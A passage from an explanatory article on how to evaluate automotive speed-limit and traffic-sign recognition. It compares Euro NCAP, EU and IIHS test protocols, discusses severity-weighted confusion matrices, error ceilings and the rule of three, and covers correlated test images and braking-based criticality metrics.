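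The small sample is a bigger limitation. According to Autocar, Thatcham says the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The press accounts also don't give the number of speed-limit changes for each car, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the event scores.

### What counting events leaves out

Event-based accuracy gives more weight to towns, where limits change often, but it does not measure how long an error lasts. If the test allows two seconds, a car that takes three seconds to display a new limit makes one error, which lasts until about 42 metres past the sign at 50 km/h. A car that displays the wrong limit for 5 km also makes one error.

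If a car shows 30 at the start of a 30 zone but switches to 50 after 100 metres, a simple count of limit changes records a success. Distance-based accuracy would count the rest of the zone as an error, so the two measures are more useful together than separately.

Neither measure depends on which limit was mistaken for which, so reading 30 as 80 counts as one wrong change, just as reading 80 as 70 does. Suppose two cars drive identical routes and each makes 60 errors of equal length, but one always reads 30 as 80 and the other always reads 80 as 70. They would get the same total distance and event scores, but with the rough costs used earlier to calculate expected cost, the first car's errors would do at least 40 times as much harm.

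### Euro NCAP scores both measures

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that awards new cars up to five stars for safety, began testing speed-limit accuracy on long public routes in 2026. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km of driving in three to five countries. The previous route was 100 km long, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*.

A car earns two points for distance-based accuracy above 80%. It earns another two for event-based accuracy of "> 80 -10%", which appears to mean above 70%. These four points are part of a vehicle-assistance score with a maximum of 40.

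The protocol counts an event whenever the true limit or the displayed limit changes, so a phantom sign counts as an error even if the true limit stays the same. The display has to change within two seconds before or after the true limit does. At low speeds, a change within 10 metres is also acceptable. A car can also score an event by ignoring a sign that does not apply, such as a limit for icy roads or for another type of vehicle.

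These definitions are recent. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025) had the same two thresholds but did not define an event or set a time window. The score still depends partly on the carmaker, because the event-based measure, unlike the distance-based measure, which covers all types of speed limit, covers only those that the carmaker claims the system can handle.

The choice of roads favours cars that do well on motorways. In each country, at least 60% of the route is motorway or similar road and only 5% to 10% is urban. There is no separate minimum for towns.

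On a 100 km part of such a route, with 10 km in town and 20 changes of limit, six urban misreadings of 0.3 km each would leave the car with the wrong limit for 1.8 km. It would be right over 98.2% of the total distance and 82% of the urban distance, but at only 70% of the changes. If the whole drive had the same results, the car would earn the two points for distance and narrowly miss the two for events. Scoring events as well as distance helps here, although the penalty is small.

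A demonstration drive also shows that a car can score very differently on speed-limit changes and on distance. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that, over 35 miles, a Volvo EX90 got 76% of the changes and 80% of the distance right, for an overall score of 78%. A Mazda CX-80 was right over 98% of the distance and scored 87% overall. If the overall score is a simple average of the two measures, as the Volvo's figures suggest, the Mazda also got about 76% of the changes right. Euro NCAP cautions that these short drives do not represent the cars' real performance.

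What Car? also says that a car needs at least 80% in this test, with a 10% tolerance, to get five stars. But in September 2026, Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to the AION UT, a Chinese electric hatchback, even though its speed-limit recognition was only 68% accurate on the road. Euro NCAP does not specify whether that figure refers to distance, events or both. Either way, strong results elsewhere can make up for poor speed-limit recognition.

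Under the protocol, a car can earn eight points for cruise control that takes its target speed from the displayed limit, twice as many as for getting the limit right. The carmaker can decide whether the driver has to confirm a new speed. Without that confirmation, a car that reads 30 as 80 can speed up by itself when traffic allows.

Euro NCAP acknowledges that errors in different directions have different effects. It describes overestimating a limit as potentially dangerous and underestimating one as frustrating for drivers. Its accuracy score nevertheless treats them alike. (On a busy motorway, underestimating can be dangerous too.)

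Euro NCAP already collects much of the data it would need to separate these errors. Its *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) specifies a front camera that can read signs by day and night, a second camera that films the dashboard, and precise satellite positioning. Testers can compare the displayed limit with the true one at each moment, so they could count how often and for how long the car showed 80 where the limit was 30.

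### The American draft tests a drop in the limit

The IIHS's June 2026 draft test uses a closed track so that testers do not have to speed on public roads. A car passes one speed-limit sign and then, at least 152 metres later, a second sign with a lower limit. The testers check whether the car displays the signs and how it responds to the lower limit. They repeat the test three times.

This is a useful case to test because a car that misses the second sign keeps a limit that is too high. But the testers drive in easy conditions, in daylight without rain, snow or fog, and avoid driving into a low sun. A car that missed one sign in ten under these conditions would still detect a given sign in all three runs about 73% of the time, assuming the runs were independent.

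Other tests check the warnings at limits of 25 and 45 mph (40 and 72 km/h). Testers drive past each sign at three speeds, from at least 5 mph to at least 15 mph over the limit, and continue for 30 seconds. If the driver can set a tolerance, they use the largest one that the car keeps after a restart, so a carmaker cannot pass with a strict default that drivers can permanently loosen. Adaptive cruise control stays off, so the tests do not show what a car would do if it set its own speed from a misread sign.

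| Test | Route | Urban share | Driving in darkness | What it measures | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU test drive | 400 km, public roads | At least 25% | At least 15% | Distance with the correct limit | 90% overall and 80% on each road type |
| Euro NCAP | At least 2,000 km, public roads | 5–10% in each country | At least 10% | Distance and events | Above 80% for distance; apparently above 70% for events |
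| IIHS draft | Closed track | None | None | Display and warnings at chosen signs | Not yet set |

The IIHS will decide how to rate the results after its first round of tests. Its draft does not specify how much missing the lower limit would reduce a car's rating, or whether showing a limit far above the true one would reduce it more than showing one slightly above.

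## How should an evaluation weight the errors that matter?

An evaluation should set a maximum rate for each dangerous confusion, rank the models that stay below those limits by their total error weighted by severity, and report errors caused by attacks separately from those caused by weather and wear. None of the official tests described above does all of this, but most of the parts already exist in research or engineering practice.

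### The procedure

An evaluator can work through six steps.

1. State the driving context: the road types, the traffic, what the car does with a reading, and whether a driver or a map can correct it.
2. List the dangerous confusions in that context by true sign and reported sign. For a stop sign, the list should include every answer that does not tell the car to stop, as well as no answer at all.
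3. Choose the disturbances. These are the weather, dirt and wear that the car will meet, and the attacks that somebody could carry out on those roads.
4. Test each confusion directly. In bad weather, this means showing the system enough examples of each true sign and counting its answers. Under attack, it means running a separate targeted attack for each dangerous answer, as Lin and colleagues do to measure group-based robustness.
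5. Combine the results by a rule chosen before the test.
6. Report the full confusion matrix for each disturbance, with a column for missed signs and a row for phantom ones.

Attack results need a slightly different table. An attacker may be able to make the model read one image of a stop sign as "80", "no entry" or "go right", so the image counts in three cells and the stop-sign row can add up to more than the number of stop-sign images.

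*YOLO-APD* (2025) presents a detector for pedestrians and other road objects. The detector reported 7% of the "30" signs as "60" and missed another 14%, so a table without a column for missed signs would have left out two-thirds of these errors. The paper also gives the raw counts, which readers need because 7% and 14% could mean one and two signs out of 14, or 70 and 140 out of 1,000.

The Institut für Neuroinformatik offers free software that displays a classifier's confusion matrix for GTSRB. Clicking on a cell brings up the misread images, so an evaluator can check whether the errors share a cause, such as glare.

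### Three ways to combine the results

A weighted sum multiplies the rate of each confusion by the severity of its consequences and by the share of signs it could affect, then adds the products. A second method sets a maximum rate for each dangerous confusion and fails any model that exceeds one. A third takes the worst result over a set of confusions, such as the highest confusion rate.

These rules can favour three different models. In the invented example below, stop signs make up 5% of the signs a car passes, 30 speed-limit signs make up 45%, and 80 speed-limit signs make up 50%. The costs come from the small cost matrix above.

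| | Cost per error | Ceiling | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as 80 | 10 | 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 30 read as 80 | 8 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 80 read as 30 | 0.2 | 5% | 1% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Total cost per 1,000 signs | | | 24.6 | 35.8 | 84.0 |
| Ceilings met | | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Highest rate | | | 4% | 4.5% | 2% |

P has the lower total, even though it reads one stop sign in 25 as an 80 limit. This is because stop signs are rare in this example and P does very well on the common 30-limit signs. But people at a junction where P misreads the stop sign gain nothing from the 30-limit signs it reads correctly elsewhere.

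Only Q meets all the ceilings. But the ceilings cover only the errors on the list. If Q also read 10% of stop signs as "go right", and the list included only "80" as a dangerous answer, Q would still pass. Doing better than required also earns no credit.

R ranks first under this rule because it has the lowest maximum rate, but the rule counts 2% of 80 signs read as 30 the same as 2% of stop signs read as 80. Multiplying each rate by the severity of the error before taking the maximum corrects this. The maximum is then 0.4 for P, 0.064 for Q and 0.2 for R, so Q ranks first.

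For ordinary driving, an evaluation should apply the ceilings first, because they prevent good results on one sign from offsetting an intolerable error on another. The sum can then rank the models that pass. Engineers can derive the ceilings from an accepted crash rate, as in the SOTIF analysis described earlier.

Separate ceilings on each dangerous error can still understate what an attacker can do. Suppose a sign has seven dangerous answers, and an attacker can cause each one on a different 1% of the sign's images. The model meets a 1% ceiling for every answer, but an attacker who accepts any of the seven succeeds on 7% of the images. An evaluator should therefore also count an image as a failure if an attack can produce any dangerous answer on it.

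Xin and colleagues define a certificate for each kind of count. Their pairwise certificate rules out one specific wrong answer, which an evaluator needs for a ceiling or the robust cost. The groupwise certificate rules out every costly answer for the image at once. Because it guarantees more, it never covers a larger change to the image than the pairwise certificate does.

### Errors by chance and errors by intent

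Natural errors depend on how often a car meets each sign in each condition, so the test should reflect those frequencies. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built such a test for German roads. They added nine kinds of degradation to GTSRB images, including rain, haze, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They chose which to combine by drawing at random from 2.7 million realistic situations generated from historical weather records and street locations.

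A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions, so the evaluator can test those conditions more heavily and then weight each condition's error rate by how often the condition occurs. Suppose a car misreads stop signs as speed-limit-80 signs 5% of the time in fog and 0.01% of the time otherwise, and 2% of its driving is in fog. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%.

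That figure doesn't predict what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can wait for fog. The infrared attack by Zimmer and colleagues works best in dim light, so weighting its success by hours of daylight would greatly understate how well it works at dusk. The attacker can also choose the sign. Model P's total is low because stop signs make up only 5% of the signs on the road, but somebody who wants to cause a crash can target a stop sign.

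For attacks, the relevant figure is the worst result over the signs, conditions and answers that the attacker can exploit. These depend on physical access, since a sign on a pole is easier to cover with stickers than one on a motorway gantry, and on what the attacker knows. Lin and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model to find the worst case, whereas Wang and colleagues had no access to the software in their four production cars and mostly failed to fool it. A report should say which kind of attacker it assumes.

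An evaluator should report the expected harm from natural errors per 1,000 signs separately from the harm an attacker could do. Adding the two would require an estimate of how often people will attack road signs, and there is no good basis for one.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Dangerous confusions should be rare, so a test may well find none. If a model makes a certain error with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

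upper limit ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Higher error rates would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. This "rule of three" is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death, and gave it for n above 30.

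So 300 trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 1%. The earlier SOTIF example allowed one failure in 100,000 encounters with a stop sign. Showing that a car meets this limit would take 300,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 100 km, that is 30 million km of driving.

Requiring zero errors also rejects many good models. A model with an error rate of 0.5% is well below a 1% ceiling, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 trials. If the test allows one error, it needs about 475 trials instead of 300. A larger test that allows several errors more reliably separates models that meet the ceiling from those that don't.

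*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding the upper limits for separate errors makes the combined estimate more pessimistic. Suppose ten answers to a stop sign would be dangerous, and a model gives none of them in 300 trials. The upper limit on the rate of each answer is 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 10%. But because the model gave none of the ten answers in those trials, the upper limit on their combined rate is also 1%.

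Claims about many ceilings at once require more trials. To be 95% confident that a model meets all of 20 ceilings, an evaluator can test each one at 99.75% confidence. The upper limit then becomes 6/n, so each 1% ceiling requires 600 clean trials instead of 300.

For attacks, these limits apply only to the method the evaluator used. Even if 300 attempts with one kind of sticker fail, a better sticker might still work every time.

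### Thirty images of one sign

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent, but images of the same sign are not independent. Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 images of each physical sign in GTSRB, so 300 clean images may come from just ten signs. If graffiti or low sun affects a sign throughout the car's approach, the model may misread all 30 images for the same reason.

The 12,630 test images therefore show only about 421 physical signs, or roughly ten per class. If images of the same sign always succeed or fail together, a perfect score on ten signs rules out only error rates above about 26%. Even a perfect GTSRB score is weak evidence that a model rarely misreads any particular class of sign.

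In practice, the correlation is usually less than perfect. If ρ is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign, m images are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 30 images of a sign are worth about two, and 300 images of ten signs are worth about 19.

Researchers who test language models face the same problem when they ask a group of questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a margin of error that widens as the answers within a group become more alike. If the answers are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the results and measures how much the score varies.

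Both methods fail when a test has no errors. Every random draw from an error-free test also has no errors, so the calculated margin is zero, however small the test was. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) more generally advises against the usual margins of error for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The cautious solution for road signs is to treat each physical sign as one trial and apply the exact form of the rule of three.

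Groß and colleagues needed image sequences, but GTSRB's test images are shuffled. They therefore used only the training set, where the images are still grouped by sign, and split it into new training and test sets.

An evaluator also can't calculate the error rate per sign by multiplying error rates per frame. If a model misreads 10% of frames, multiplying that rate over ten frames gives a one in ten billion chance of misreading all ten. But if the same glare affects every frame, the chance could be close to 10%. The reliable method is to count each sign once, as Wang and colleagues do.

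### Does the ranking survive other costs?

Because total cost is a plain sum, an evaluator can easily find which costs would change the order of two models. In the example above, P's total is 24.6 and Q's is 35.8. If c is the cost of reading a stop sign as 80, P's total is 2c + 4.6 and Q's is 0.25c + 33.3, which are equal at c ≈ 16.4. The original cost was 10, so doubling it would put Q ahead, and the evaluator shouldn't rely on P's lead.

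When the weights for several confusions are uncertain, the evaluator can choose a plausible range for each and test the leading model with the weights least favorable to it. Confusions that the leading model makes more often than the other model get their highest plausible weight, and those it makes less often get their lowest. If it still leads, no other choice of weights within the ranges can reverse the order.

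Results from Gao and colleagues allow this check on real classifiers. They attacked three image networks on GTSRB and a second sign dataset, ArTS, using projected gradient descent with changes limited to 3% of the pixel range. They weight one level 2 error, which may lead to a serious accident, as heavily as ten level 1 errors. The table leaves out the third network, AlexNet, which was the least accurate and made the most errors at both levels on both datasets.

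| Signs | Model | Accuracy under attack | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 |
| GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 |
| ArTS | VGG16 | 90.24% | 26 | 238 |
| ArTS | EfficientNetB0 | 92.14% | 40 | 220 |

On both sets, the less accurate of these two models has the lower weighted error total. On GTSRB, EfficientNetB0 makes fewer errors at levels 1 and 2, so its total is lower for any weights on those levels. Its lower accuracy comes from about 184 extra errors at level 0, which have no weight. Some level 0 ratings are doubtful, such as the one for a stop sign read as "go right". But even if level 0 errors counted as much as level 1 errors, EfficientNetB0 would still have the lower total as long as a level 2 error counted more than about 2.1 times as much.

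On ArTS, VGG16 has the lower weighted error whenever a level 2 error counts more than about 1.3 times as much as a level 1 error, so the exact choice of 10 matters little. The small number of errors is a bigger concern. If the two counts of level 2 errors vary independently, the difference of 14 has a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. A ranking is reliable only if it holds under other plausible weights and is unlikely to be due to chance.

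When an evaluation compares many models, one may also rank first by chance. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair of models, including comparisons a researcher might prefer to leave out.

### Judging errors by the braking they demand

Another approach is to calculate what an error would make the car do, which reduces the need to assign weights to errors. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri of research up to May 2025, argues that perception errors spread into planning and control in ways that static benchmarks rarely capture.

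Researchers have proposed several measures for detectors of cars and pedestrians. One, called PKL, compares the path a car would plan from the detector's output with the path it would plan from the true scene. Another, EC-IoU, scores how well a detected box matches the real object and gives more weight to the part nearest the car. Others weight each object by its distance, direction of travel and time to collision.

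In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) express each error as a physical effort. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need at any moment while the object stays undetected. For a phantom object, they calculate the unnecessary loss of speed by multiplying the average braking the object would require by how long it lasts. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

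For a phantom that stands still, the braking needed is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car at 8 m/s with a phantom 25 metres ahead would brake at about 1.4 m/s². That is gentle, but one phantom in their data lasted 19 seconds and added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

They tested three detection systems on two public sets of driving data. These are the results for cars on one of them, nuScenes:

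| System | Phantoms | Total speed loss from phantoms | Missed objects | Total peak braking for missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less unnecessary slowing, because its phantoms were milder on average. BEVFusion did far better on phantoms but worst on missed cars, so choosing between it and the others still requires judging which error is worse. On the second dataset, the ranking of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint on speed loss reversed. Across all the tests, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error.

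The figures are better for finding errors worth a closer look than for measuring danger. The worst phantom scored a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h), more than any car could lose. The method also has no information about lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the measures for screening, not for safety certification.

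An evaluator can apply the same formula to a stop sign that a car misreads at first and then reads correctly, with R as the distance left to the stop line when the car corrects its reading. At 50 km/h, a car that corrects the reading at 40 metres needs to brake at 2.7 m/s², which is moderate on the researchers' scale. At 20 metres, it needs 6.1 m/s², which falls in their most severe category. The evaluator could weight late readings by the braking they require, without guessing at crash rates.

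It doesn't work when a 30 sign is read as 80, because that error gives the car no reason to brake. The harm comes from the extra speed if somebody steps into the road, so the evaluator still needs a curve relating speed to injury risk and an estimate of how often that happens.

### Objections

The objection that weights are subjective also applies to a plain average, as the discussion of cost matrices showed. An evaluator can answer it by publishing the weights and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. Setting ceilings instead removes the need to decide how many minor errors equal one serious error, though someone still has to choose the limits.

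Critics can also object that developers will train their models to do well on the list. If the list is sound, this is partly desirable, because a model trained not to read stop signs as speed limits is safer. But the model may then make more of the errors that are not on the list. When Xin and colleagues protected the cat class, their model labeled many more dogs as cats. An evaluator can discourage such shifts by keeping some test images and attacks secret and by adding a few unlisted confusions to each round. Average accuracy would show a general decline, but a shift like the one between cats and dogs may be visible only in the full confusion matrix.

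The strongest case for reporting an average is that it also covers confusions nobody foresaw. A list of harmful confusions may omit a new sign, a new kind of road or a misreading that engineers wrongly thought harmless. Untargeted robust accuracy gives some protection against all of these, because group-based robustness on the same images can't be lower, whatever confusions are later added to the list. This holds only if the attacks found every possible error, and guaranteeing that takes a certificate rather than a test.

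An evaluation should therefore report the average and could set a minimum for it, but a high average shouldn't excuse exceeding the ceiling on severe errors. Gao and colleagues also tested a system that takes a majority vote among their three networks. Under the same attack on GTSRB, it classified 61.74% of the signs correctly, compared with 55.47% for EfficientNetB0 alone. But it made 338 errors at the highest severity level, while EfficientNetB0 made 118. This is probably because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three disagreed.
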